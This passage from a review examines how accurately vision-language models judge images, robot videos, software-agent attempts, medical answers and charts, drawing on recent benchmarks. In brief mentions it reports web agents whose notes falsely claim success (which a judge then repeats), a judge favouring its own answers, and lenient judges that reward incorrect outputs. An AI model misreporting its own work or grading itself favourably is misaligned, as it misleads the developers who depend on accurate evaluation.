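*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces overall scores with checklists of yes/no questions, such as whether a jacket in the generated picture matches the one in the reference photograph. Five people answered 5,924 of these questions about 800 pictures. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Doubao 1.8, which come from three different companies, each matched the majority answer about 85% of the time. The benchmark's top three image generators were also the same, in the same order, whether Gemini or GPT-5.4 was the judge.

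*WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses videos of simulated physical events, such as a cube falling into water. Coding agents write the simulation programs, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20 frames from each video on four criteria. On 231 cases, its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those of human experts, which was higher than the experts' correlation of 0.62 with each other.

Other evidence doesn't rely on human ratings. Li and colleagues had a small VLM write eight answers to each question in a difficult exam benchmark and let a judge pick the best. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Part of this gain may come from GPT-4o solving the questions itself, but the result shows that a judge can be useful even if it gets a third of hard pairs wrong.

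These results suggest that a strong judge can be about as good as one extra human annotator, at a small fraction of the cost. People disagree with each other, so it isn't reasonable to expect a model to agree with them perfectly.

### Weaknesses in that case

WorldSolver's result is the most striking but also the least certain, because the correlation of 0.62 between experts comes from only 40 shared cases. A standard 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.78, which includes the judge's 0.73.

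Even if both figures are exact, they don't mean that the judge is better than an expert. The judge's score is an average of five runs, which removes some of its random variation, while the correlation between two experts is lowered by random variation in both experts' scores. If the experts' errors are independent, a judge that perfectly matched their underlying consensus would have a correlation of about 0.79 (the square root of 0.62) with a single expert. So 0.73 is a good result, but a consistent judge can easily exceed the correlation between two people.

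GPT-5.6 Sol was both the judge and one of the models tested. Its judgments made up half the score of each working program, and it came first with 48.7%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 46.7%. The comparison with experts supports its judgments in general, but doesn't show whether it favours its own programs by a point or two, which would matter with a lead this small.

Some of the 85% agreement in MDMR-Bench could be due to chance, because most of the answers were probably "yes". Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.64, which implies that chance alone would give about 59% agreement. For the human annotators, Zheng and colleagues report 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, a different measure that also corrects for chance. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the judge seems to have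 agreed with people clearly less than people agreed with each other.

In VIF-Bench, a model's average scores can agree well with people's even when its scores on one criterion agree much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average scores had a correlation of 0.74 with people's, and GPT-5's had 0.78. But on following the drawn instructions, the criterion the benchmark was designed around, Gemini's correlation was 0.53 and GPT-5's was 0.76. On scene coherence, GPT-5's correlation was only 0.53, though people reached only 0.58 with each other. For a developer who cares about one criterion, the agreement on that criterion is therefore more useful than the average.

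All three groups needed a working judge for their benchmark, and MDMR-Bench's authors did its annotation themselves. This doesn't justify rejecting the numbers, but published validations probably make judges in general look better than they are, because a group whose judge fails such a check is likely to change the judge or the prompt before publishing.

Agreement with people also has limited value when people can't see the fault. In one WorldSolver case, a simulation of colliding billiard balls got a visual score of 99.5 out of 100, but the recorded data showed that momentum wasn't conserved. An expert looking at the same frames would probably have missed this too.

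### From correlations to single pairs

The three validations concern scores or checklists, not preference pairs. A correlation can be converted into an approximate rate of agreement on pairs. If the judge's and the person's scores jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation $r$, the probability that they put two randomly chosen items in the same order is

$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

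For the correlation of 0.78 in VIF-Bench, this gives about 78% agreement. The judge would still order about 22 of every 100 random pairs differently from a person, even though its correlation with people is almost as high as people's correlation with each other. Two people with a correlation of 0.80 would disagree on about 20 pairs. A judge with a correlation of 0.53, as on scene coherence, would disagree with a person on 32.

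Random pairs are also easier to judge than many of the pairs used in training. The images in VIF-Bench come from generators of very different quality, with average scores from 3.9 to 7.6 out of 10, so much of the correlation may come from the judge telling good generators from bad ones. Two outputs of the same generator are usually closer in quality, and the correlation is weak evidence that the judge can order them. Robot frames had the same problem, with much less accurate labels for frames a few steps apart.

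Correlations can be higher still when calculated across whole systems, because errors on single items partly cancel. Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and a judge matches their choice 70% of the time, whichever generator they prefer. The judge will pick A on about 420 of the 600 prompts where people prefer A and about 120 of the other 400, or 540 in total. It will therefore almost certainly rank A first, as people do, even though about 300 of its 1,000 labels are wrong.

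A judge that mislabels many single pairs can be relied on to rank two models correctly only if its errors don't favour one of them. Suppose people prefer model A on 600 of 1,000 prompts and model B on the other 400. A judge biased towards B's style might be wrong on 40% of the prompts where people prefer A, but only 15% of those where they prefer B. It makes 300 errors, so it agrees with people on 70% of prompts, but it picks A only 420 times and ranks B first. Agreement on single pairs therefore doesn't determine whether the ranking is right, and the ranking can be right even when many of the single labels are wrong.

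In MDMR-Bench, errors in single answers seem to cancel when the answers are combined. For Gemini 3 Pro, Zheng and colleagues report a Pearson correlation with people of 0.643 and a Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, of 0.862. The two measures are always equal for single yes/no answers, so the higher figure must describe scores that combine several answers. Accurate combined scores are enough for a benchmark, but a reward model uses the single answers as training labels, so the lower figure is a better guide to their quality.

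### What judges still fail to see

Li and colleagues concluded that judges fail mainly at basic perception rather than reasoning. In VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the pairs that depended on whether an object was in the picture, and Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 80.9% of those that depended on recognising things such as text or positions. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%.

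This comparison is not entirely fair. The perception pairs were chosen because four small models got them wrong, while the reasoning pairs were not. The pattern is also weaker among the best judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72.5% on the pairs about hallucinated image content and 64.2% on the reasoning pairs, while GPT-4o scored 67.6% and 70.5%. The benchmark does show that small judges make many of the same perceptual errors. Of the 895 hard pairs with an error label, 531 depended on whether something was present in the image.

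It is less clear how much of this weakness remains in stronger judges. The reasoning task in Multimodal RewardBench 2 includes spatial reasoning and questions that depend heavily on perception, and every judge in the table above scored lowest on it. GPT-5 scored only slightly lower on it than on text to image, at 70.2% compared with 70.5%. It led GPT-4o by 18 points on reasoning and by 9 to 13 points on the other tasks. But the reasoning task mixes perception with logic, so the scores don't show which caused the remaining errors.

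## Accuracy on medical images, robot scenes and other specialised tasks

On general material, the strongest judges agreed with people on roughly 65% to 80% of hard pairs. Researchers have run comparable tests on medical images, assistance for blind people, robot video, software agents and charts, but many of these tests don't use preference pairs. Instead, the judge may have to name a fault, give a score from 1 to 5, or decide whether an attempt succeeded. Guessing works better on some of these tasks than on others, so a judge's result means little unless we know how well guessing would do.

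### Medical images

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 VLMs as judges of answers about X-rays, tissue slides and other medical images. The 1,026 cases cover 13 organ systems, and each has an image, a question and two answers drawn at random from those of 12 VLMs. Three general practitioners, each with four or five years' experience, picked the better answer on six criteria, including accuracy, comprehensiveness and overall quality. Guessing would match their choices 50% of the time, and always picking the first answer would match them 51.3% of the time.

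OpenAI's o1 did best, at 68.9%, followed by Qwen2-VL-72B at 65.3% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 65.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 60.3%. The five models built for medicine scored between 51.3% and 57.8%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't show how accurate current judges are.

In one case, GPT-4o compared two answers about the condition of a retina shown in a fluorescein angiogram, a photograph taken after an injection of dye that makes the retina's blood vessels visible. One answer was that there are abnormal blood vessels. The other was that the image shows the retina's blood vessels, which supply oxygen and nutrients, and that would be true of any retina. GPT-4o preferred the general answer on every criterion. Its reason was that this answer covers possible abnormalities and blockages, but the answer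 mentions neither. Ding and colleagues don't state which answer the doctors chose, but the judge's reason is wrong in either case.

Ding and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than three of five small VLMs could answer, so the overall scores don't indicate accuracy on routine cases. The scores are also close to those of same-generation judges on hard general pairs, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro's 67.2% on VL-RewardBench, so the medical content may account for less of the difficulty than it seems to.

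The reference labels are also open to doubt. A general practitioner lacks the specialist training of a radiologist or pathologist, so a judge that disagrees with the label on a tissue slide may be right. Ding and colleagues checked 84 uncertain cases and report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer, but this is guaranteed when three people choose between two options.

The reported numbers also contain errors. According to the text, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-72B scored 76% on heart images, but in the results table both have 72%, and two other models have 76%. GPT-4o's overall score in the table is 52.1%, but its 13 organ scores average 56.3%. The heart column supposedly covers 80 cases, but 72% of 80 is not a whole number. Most scores in that column are multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 cases. With that few, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points.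 The overall ranking is probably still informative for most models, but these scores aren't good evidence that judges are more accurate on heart images than on eye images.

### Answers for blind and partially sighted people

The labels in *VIABLE* are faults that Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted into reference answers, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of which answer is better. The answers are about video clips of streets, indoor scenes and hand movements, and the model added one or two faults to each, following written definitions of 12 types. Two researchers checked 200 altered answers and found the intended fault in 94.8% of them, so wrong labels can explain only a small part of the judges' errors.

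A judge could name up to two faults per answer, so for answers with a single fault, guessing two of the 12 types at random would include the right one about 17% of the time. GPT-5.4 found the fault 52.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it 45.9% of the time. The five small open models scored between 14.9% and 24.6%, so the weakest did worse than guessing. When an answer had two faults, GPT-5.4 found at least one 78.9% of the time and both 20.6% of the time.

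Preference labels only require a judge to notice that one answer is worse, which is easier than naming the fault. In another test, judges compared the reference answer with a faulty version of it, once in each order. GPT-5.4 chose the reference both times for 65.4% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 50.2%. Independent guesses would give 25%, and the small models scored 23% to 35%. If each order counts separately, at least 72% of GPT-5.4's choices were right, which is about what GPT-5 averaged on Multimodal RewardBench 2. So a strong judge's preferences do not become much less accurate on this material, though the two sets of pairs may differ in difficulty.

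GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were weak at detecting the same three types of fault: leaving out important visible information, contradicting an earlier statement, and giving a definite answer when the image is too unclear for one. In one example, the altered answer omits a seating area and declares the path safe. Omissions are hard to detect because there is no false statement to check against the video, so the judge has to work out what a good answer would have included. The weakness on contradictions is more surprising, since a judge can find them without looking at the video.

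GPT-5.4 chose its own answer over the reference in 94.2% of pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B, a weaker judge, did so in 87.8%, although it could name only a quarter of the single faults. Kimi-VL-A3B, the weakest at naming faults, did so in 14.8%. Some of these choices may have been defensible, but it is still sensible to keep a judge's own outputs out of the pairs it labels.

### Robot video

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 2,831 videos of real robots. The judge watches an attempt and scores the result from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete). People had already scored 1,000 of the attempts, which come from RoboArena, a project that compares robot policies. The other videos come from demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. To get failures, Lee and colleagues cut some videos short and paired others with instructions the robot had carried out only partly or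 not at all. One person then checked each label.

A judge's error is the average distance between its score and the label. With labels spread evenly from 1 to 5, random guessing would be off by an average of 1.6 points, and always answering 3 would be off by 1.2. Among 20 general VLMs and robotics models, the average error ranged from 0.69 to 1.61. Lee and colleagues also trained two judges, and RoboReward 8B was the better of the two. The table gives errors for four judges on some of the 23 sets of recordings.

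| Recordings | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | RoboReward 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table, making coffee | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Picking up and stacking objects | 1.17 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Moving objects without gripping them | 0.87 | 1.49 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Unfolding a towel with two arms | 1.37 | 1.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| RoboArena | 1.03 | 1.23 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Average of all 23 sets | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

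The average scores don't show how much the judges' ranking changes from task to task. Gemini 3 Pro was far better than GPT-5 at judging stacking, but far worse at judging objects that the robot pushed or turned without gripping them. All four judges did badly on the towel, which fits the earlier trouble with folded cloth and sleeves in robot training. A developer therefore can't choose a judge for one robot based on its average score across many robots.

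RoboArena is probably the best guide to how these judges would perform in training, because its videos show real policies failing. It makes up more than a third of the videos but counts for only one twenty-third of the average score. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored below their own averages on RoboArena, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher there than either. Qwen3-VL-8B trailed GPT-5 by 13 points on the general pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, so a judge's rank on familiar material may not carry over to robots.

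GPT-5 mini was the most accurate general model, with an average error of 0.69. But it also helped write and check the labels, and the person who verified each label saw its reasoning. This may have lowered its measured error. On RoboArena its error was 0.86, about the same as Qwen3-VL-8B's.

Two of the wrong judgements are about opening a drawer. In one video, the gripper fails to grasp the handle, slips to the right and leaves the drawer shut. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained on robot data partly to estimate progress, scored this attempt 5 out of 5. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a video in which the robot pulls the drawer open. A preference label based on these scores would favour the failed attempt.

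Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe both videos. It correctly described the box, the handle and the cans in the background. But its description of the failed attempt had the fingers closing around the handle and dragging the box, while its description of the successful one ended with the gripper ready to grasp. The model seems to have described a typical sequence of events instead of what happened in the videos. Training on this model's scores raised a robot's success rate at opening a drawer from 10% to 45%, compared with 90% when it trained on a person's verdicts.

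### Web and desktop agents

Software agents leave a record of screenshots and actions, from which the judge has to decide whether the agent did what the user asked. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 attempts at tasks on websites, including shops, forums and workplace software. Six experts labelled the attempts, and when two of them labelled the same one, they agreed on whether it had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

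Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision, the share of attempts marked successful that really were. Precision is the important measure for a developer who wants to train a new agent on successful attempts. GPT-4o did best, at 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed were failures. A judge that passed every attempt would have a precision equal to the agents' success rate, which was at most 55.1% for any agent on the three largest groups of tasks. GPT-4o was therefore much better than guessing, but it still passed too many failures for its verdicts to be safe training data.

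The best result came from GPT-4o when it was given a text outline of the final web page and no screenshot. With the screenshot instead of the outline, precision was 68.1%. This suggests that poor visual perception was not the main problem. In one case, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In other cases, the agent's own notes contained a false claim of success, and the judge repeated it.

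These errors also reversed the ranking of two agents on one set of websites. Experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33.3%, while the GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%. The judge overestimated both rates, but Qwen2.5-VL's by much more.

*CUARewardBench* (2025) covers desktop programs such as spreadsheets, an email client and an image editor. People labelled 139 attempts as successful and 133 as failed, so guessing would be right about half the time. The best of seven open VLMs, GLM-4.5V, judged 82.0% of attempts correctly, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged 62.1% correctly. A prompt with stricter criteria for success lowered GLM-4.5V's accuracy only slightly, to 80.1%. Its judgements of success became more reliable, with 83% correct instead of 77%, but its judgements of failure became less reliable, with 78% correct instead of 90%.

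Judging single steps was harder than judging whole attempts. GLM-4.5V judged at most 67.9% of 346 steps correctly, while calling every step good would have been correct for 52.6%. The annotators deliberately picked good steps that were not obvious and bad ones that looked reasonable, so accuracy on ordinary steps may be higher. But a developer who wants to reward an agent step by step, as in much robot training, should expect less reliable labels than for whole attempts.

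### Charts

According to *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), some spreadsheet assistants and dashboard generators already use a VLM to choose between candidate charts. Charts are common on the web, so they are more familiar to VLMs than retinal scans are. Judging them still requires reading exact values and knowing what makes a chart clear.

Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 13 open models with at most 9 billion parameters on pairs of captions and answers about charts. The best, LLaVA-Critic-7B, agreed with the reference labels on 77% to 80% of pairs. These labels came from GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, not from people. The result therefore shows that a small judge can reproduce a larger one's judgments, but not that either judges charts well. On captions about trends, LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed with LLaVA-Critic-70B on 85.1%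 of pairs and with GPT-4o on 69.0%, so part of its score may come from tendencies that the two related models share.

In *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), GPT-5's ratings of the quality and appearance of charts had a correlation of only 0.428 with those of human experts. If the ratings follow a bell-shaped distribution, GPT-5 and the experts would put about 64% of random pairs of charts in the same order. The same conversion gives 78% for GPT-5's scores of generated pictures in VIF-Bench.

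Newer models still have this problem. *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested strong VLMs as judges of programs that redraw a given chart. The judges were biased by the order of the candidates, accepted too many charts and had difficulty matching visual style. Models trained with reinforcement learning were unexpectedly lenient. Leniency is a serious fault in a reward signal because a model can be rewarded for an incorrect chart.

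### Models trained for the domain

Using models that already specialise in the domain has given discouraging results so far. The medical models came close to chance. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 ranked eleventh of 22 on robot video, behind several general models. GUI-OWL-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B trained to operate computers, was a slightly worse judge of desktop attempts than the original with both prompts.

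ChartGemma, a model specialised for charts, scored 0% in the tests by Laskar and colleagues, whereas choosing at random would get about half the pairs right. It failed to follow the instructions or to reply in the required format, and Laskar and colleagues counted every unreadable reply as wrong, so the score doesn't show how well it judges captions. They suggest that its training data lacked instructions about judging. The same explanation may partly apply to other specialised models, because a model can learn to answer questions about charts or scans without learning to compare two answers.

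Training on judgements themselves has worked better, at least for robots. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on about 45,000 scored videos produced RoboReward 8B and cut the average error from 0.89 to 0.67. RoboReward 8B was still poor on some recordings, such as those of table-setting, where its error was more than four times GPT-5's.

The variety of the training data seems to matter. SE-WSM-7B learned to judge desktop agents from 860 attempts at 43 tasks, all in Chrome. It was right 54.8% of the time on *CUARewardBench*, which covers ten categories of software, compared with 59.6% for the model it started from.

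Ding and colleagues also trained two medical judges from Qwen2-VL-7B, using 10,000 difficult questions but no doctors' preferences. They trained one to imitate answers from the larger Qwen2-VL-72B, which raised agreement with the doctors from 52.2% to 57.5%. For the other, they treated the larger model's answers as preferred and those of a 2-billion-parameter model as rejected, which raised agreement to 54.9%. Switching to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer general model of the same size, would have raised agreement more, to 65.0%, without any such training.

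In *VIABLE*, training Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 examples with known faults changed its accuracy on single faults by less than one point. Its accuracy rose by 3 to 6 points when it was given the output of programs that detect objects, estimate depth and track movement, and checked for one group of faults at a time. GPT-5.4 gained 2 to 6 points. But each judgement took 64 to 124 seconds instead of about 13.5, which would make it hard to produce the thousands of labels that a reward model needs.

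### Missed details, missing knowledge and different standards

Wrong labels can have different causes, which call for different remedies but can't be identified from the label alone. *CUARewardBench* sorts 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors by cause, attributing 16 to misread screenshots, 9 to misunderstood actions and 8 to missing knowledge. These shares are rough because the sample is small and covers only one model.

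A missed detail is the easiest of these to recognise. An agent had to strike through a line of text and left out the last few characters, and the judge passed the attempt. Even someone who didn't know the software would see the mistake by looking closely at the screenshot. The drawer errors are similar, because a person can see at once whether the drawer is open. A closer view or a mark where the agent clicked may help here. According to *CUARewardBench*, such marks greatly reduced errors about actions.

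A sharper image doesn't help a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge. In one case, a user asked for larger text, and the agent magnified the whole screen instead. The judge recognised what had happened but passed the attempt because it lacked the knowledge that Ubuntu has separate settings for text size and screen magnification. A developer who knew this fact was needed could add it to the prompt in one sentence, but teaching a judge to read an angiogram would take far more.

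Some of the medical results fit this explanation. On abdominal images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the doctors on 68% of choices about which answer was more comprehensive, but on only 52% of choices about which was more accurate. A judge can partly assess comprehensiveness from the text, but has to know what the scan shows to assess accuracy. The gap was similar for chest images. For brain and breast images, however, Claude did better on accuracy, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

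A judge may also see the image correctly and know the subject, yet apply the wrong standard. Redundant text is a minor nuisance to sighted readers, but blind users have to listen to it before reaching the useful part of an answer, so *VIABLE* counts it as a fault. MiniCPM-V4.5 preferred the padded version of an answer in 80.3% of pairs, regardless of the order in which the two answers appeared. GPT-5.4 did so in only 2.9%, which shows that a general model can apply this standard.

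In the medical test, agreement far below 50% points to a difference in standards, because a judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50%. On abdominal images, the general model GLM-4V matched the doctors on 81% of choices about comprehensiveness but only 37% of choices about creativity. The judge's prompt defined creativity as originality and innovation. The doctors' guideline included an example of a creative answer, which detects subtle signs and proposes an early diagnosis. The judge may have rewarded unusual wording while the doctors rewarded clinical insight. If so, adding the guideline's example to the prompt would be a simple change.

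The causes can be hard to separate in a single case. GPT-4o may have preferred the general answer about the retina because it failed to detect the abnormal vessels, because it lacked the knowledge to recognise them as abnormal, or because it tends to favour broad explanations. Its written reasons fit the third cause best, but they also contained a false claim about the answer, so they are weak evidence of the cause.

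The largest group of errors in the *CUARewardBench* analysis, 19 of 53, has none of these causes. In one, an agent correctly set a comma as the decimal separator. The judge acknowledged that the setting was right, then reasoned its way to the opposite verdict. In the one remaining error, the agent had compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot showed the file size, so even a better judge could not have settled the case from the images. A short script could have checked the file size.

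## Telling an unfamiliar domain from a hard question

Judges' low scores on retinal scans, unfolded towels and charts may have causes other than unfamiliarity. A specialised benchmark may also have closer pairs, less reliable reference labels or smaller visual details than a general one, and each of these lowers a judge's score. The remedy depends on the cause. A developer whose judge handles infrared images badly can look for a better one or train the current one on them. But if the pairs are close calls, another judge may do no better, and people may disagree about them too.

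### Other reasons for a low score

Suppose a judge is right on 95% of clear pairs and 70% of close ones, whatever the images show. On everyday photographs, where a fifth of the pairs are close, it scores 90%. On satellite images, where four fifths are close, it scores 75%. The 15-point drop comes entirely from the larger share of close pairs, because the judge handles both kinds of image equally well.

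Differences in difficulty explain much of the variation in real scores. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, gave 33 VLMs the same 12,855 questions on 13 kinds of visual task, such as counting and reading text. For each pair of tasks, they used the average accuracy of the other models to predict which task a given model would score lower on. The predictions were right in 94% of cases, with larger gaps counting for more. So a low score on one kind of task usually reflects something that affects most models.

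A difficulty that all the models share could still come from unfamiliarity, if they all lack the same training material. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found similar weaknesses in models trained on different web collections, including private ones, and suggests that the same things are rare in all of them. Comparing models can therefore reveal a weakness peculiar to one judge, but not one that all judges share.

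Errors in the reference labels also lower a judge's score. If a judge is right on 85% of pairs, the labels are right on 95%, and their errors are independent, the judge matches the labels on 81.5% of pairs. If the labels are right on only 80%, agreement drops to 71%, although the judge is just as accurate.

*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect of doubtful labels might be. Judges compared the outputs of computer vision methods, such as depth maps and 3D models. The reference answer was whichever output the original paper's authors had called best, usually their own. Two people also answered some of the questions without knowing the reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reference on 80.9% of the 47 questions where both people did, but on only 60.0% of the 60 where at least one did not. Difficulty probably explains some of that gap, because people also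 disagree more on close calls.

Sometimes the judge can't see what it needs. In one *VisionQ* example, two of six judges chose the reference answer when they saw only the candidates and the full question, and all six chose it once they also saw the image the methods had started from. The relevant detail can also be too small. If the camera is far away, a drawer's two-centimetre opening may cover only a few pixels, and a judge could miss it even in an ordinary photograph.

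### Splitting a fall into parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a formal way to separate these causes. Their running example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs. They trained it on data from West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, and its accuracy in Maryland was 61%. Let $P$ be the old setting and $Q$ the new one, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's error rates on cases of type $x$ in each. $S$ is a mix of the cases that are common in both settings. The rise in errors is then

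$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard but familiar cases}}+\underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{same cases, different answers}}+\underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or unseen cases}}$$

where $E_S$, for example, means the average over the cases in $S$. The sum is exact because the terms involving $S$ cancel.

In the drawer-judging task, a test set with more close calls raises the first term, the workshop's rule that drawers must be open exactly ten centimetres raises the second, and infrared images raise the third.

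The middle term compares error rates on the same kind of case, so it uses only cases that occur in both settings. To find them, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two settings apart and give more weight to the cases it can't place confidently. They also warn that the division between the first and last terms is somewhat arbitrary, and this division is what separates hard cases from unfamiliar ones. Outsiders rarely have a VLM judge's training data to use as $P$. A developer could use labelled everyday pairs instead, but if hardly any of them resemble the new images, there are few cases on which to compare error rates.

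### Changing one thing at a time

A more practical method is to change one feature of a pair and keep everything else the same, including the right answer. Most benchmarks don't allow this kind of matched comparison. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) points out that earlier collections use different image pairs for each task, such as rating quality or checking safety, which makes it hard to learn how a model decides. The paper therefore tests several criteria on the same images.

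*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) shows how an unmatched comparison can make harder text look like an effect of misleading pictures. The study asked 13 VLMs to label how figurative an idiom was in each of 200 sentences, ignoring any attached picture. The models agreed with people less often on the sentences that people had seen with misleading pictures than on those they had seen with matching ones. This gap was largest when the models labelled all the sentences without pictures, so the first set of sentences was harder in itself.

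The same experiment shows why total accuracy isn't enough. Adding a matching picture changed 20.5% of the labels and adding a misleading one changed 19.4%, yet agreement with people stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% because the gains and losses cancelled out. A matched test should therefore count the choices that change and compare that count with a baseline, since some choices change for trivial reasons. Omar and colleagues found that deleting the instruction to ignore the picture changed 11.6% of the labels. Their experiment tested text labels, not preferences between pairs, but the same reasoning applies to both.

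### The same pairs in 25 languages

MM-JudgeBench applies this idea to preference pairs. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) took the pairs from VL-RewardBench and used Gemini 3 Pro to translate each question and both answers from English into 24 other languages. The image and the preferred answer stay the same, so a change in accuracy should come from the language. They tested 22 VLMs, showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the judges.

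| Judge | English | Kazakh | Average of 25 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6 | 62.0 | 68.8 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0 | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.2 | 40.1 | 45.0 |

Kazakh was the only one of the 25 languages with few resources for training models, and most judges did worst on it. GPT-5's scores varied by less than two points across the languages, from 80.6% to 82.5%, while Qwen3-VL-32B's ranged from 62.0% in Kazakh to 70.5% in Italian. A developer who knew only the English scores would not have expected the open models' scores to drop so much more in other languages.

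The order of the answers also mattered more outside English. Laskar and colleagues measured this as the difference in accuracy between the two orders. The difference averaged 15.8 points in English and 31.2 in other languages for the InternVL-3.5 models, 5.1 and 10.0 for Gemma-3, and 11.0 and 14.4 for Qwen3-VL. These averages include very small models, which had some of the largest differences. The measure can also understate inconsistency, because the difference is zero if reversing the order turns ten right choices into wrong ones and ten wrong choices into right ones.

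The main doubt is whether translation changed only the language. With two weaker translation models, Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 64.4% and then to 58.1%, a larger drop than it had in Kazakh. A poor translation can obscure the detail that makes an answer wrong. Laskar and colleagues reply that the judges' ranking stayed the same with every translator, but that doesn't show that the differences between languages are real. Their human checks are reassuring but limited. They translated the text back into English, and an annotator rated about 200 of the results, roughly eight per language, and found serious errors in 0.5%. A native speaker checked the translations only for Bengali.

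GPT-5's scores are better evidence that the Kazakh versions preserved the difference between the two answers. If they had often obscured it, GPT-5's accuracy should have fallen too, but it fell only 1.1 points, compared with 7.6 for Qwen3-VL-32B on the same text. GPT-5 could be coping better with awkward wording, but most of the gap probably reflects how well each model knows Kazakh. Developers can run the same check at little expense by having a second, stronger judge score the same pairs.

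Another set of pairs, about charts, is weaker evidence because GPT-5 supplied the preference labels. In a sample of 300, at least two of three people agreed with GPT-5 93.5% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B matched GPT-5 on 70.9% of these pairs in English and 64.7% in Kazakh. The benchmark shows how much unfamiliar text can affect a judge, but neither set has unfamiliar images, so it can't be used to predict the effect of infrared images.

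### Damaged medical images

In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) changed the images instead. They had sixteen open VLMs, five of them built for medicine, rate the quality of each image from 1 to 5. The images came from MediMeta-C, which contains clean and damaged versions of seven kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal scans. It applies seven kinds of damage (two kinds of blur, two of noise, and changes to brightness, contrast and pixel size), each at five levels of severity.

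Pixelation lowered the average score by 20.6%, while changes in brightness lowered it by only 0.8%. The largest average fall for one kind of image was 34.4%, for pixelated cross-sectional scans of the retina. These results don't support Ouaari and colleagues' conclusion that pixelation reduces the models' performance, because a pixelated scan really is worse and a good judge of quality should give it a lower score. Nobody rated the images for comparison, so the results can't show whether 20.6% is too much or too little.

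The score increases are harder to justify. InternVL-14B scored one set of mammograms 31.4% higher after random black and white specks were added, and InternVL-8B scored another set 30.8% higher. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the models may mistake the specks for the small calcium deposits that doctors look for in mammograms. A judge may not be able to tell a defect from the content in an unfamiliar kind of image.

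They also added a sentence about where each clean image came from, without changing the image. The right score stays the same, so this is a proper matched comparison. Saying an image came from a "world class" institution raised scores by 17.2% on average, and saying it came from an old device lowered them by 14.7%. For two medical models, the old-device sentence lowered scores by almost 38%. InternVL-8B's scores for one set of mammograms rose by 95.6% on average across all the added sentences, flattering and unflattering, so that model may have reacted more to the presence of an extra sentence than to its meaning.

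These results are for quality scores, and preferences may behave differently. A judge that scores every noisy image too highly could still choose correctly between two noisy images, because the error affects both. The models also used the scale differently, with average scores for clean images ranging from 1.5 to 4.0, which wouldn't matter in a direct comparison.

For preference labels, a better test would be to change both candidates in the same way. A developer could take 200 labelled pairs of ordinary drawer frames, make both frames look like infrared images, and have the judge compare them again. The frame with the more open drawer is still the right choice. People should label the converted frames too, in case the conversion has made it hard to see how far each drawer is open. If the judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% while people still choose correctly, the drop is due to the look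 of the images rather than the difficulty of the comparison.

### Distance between images

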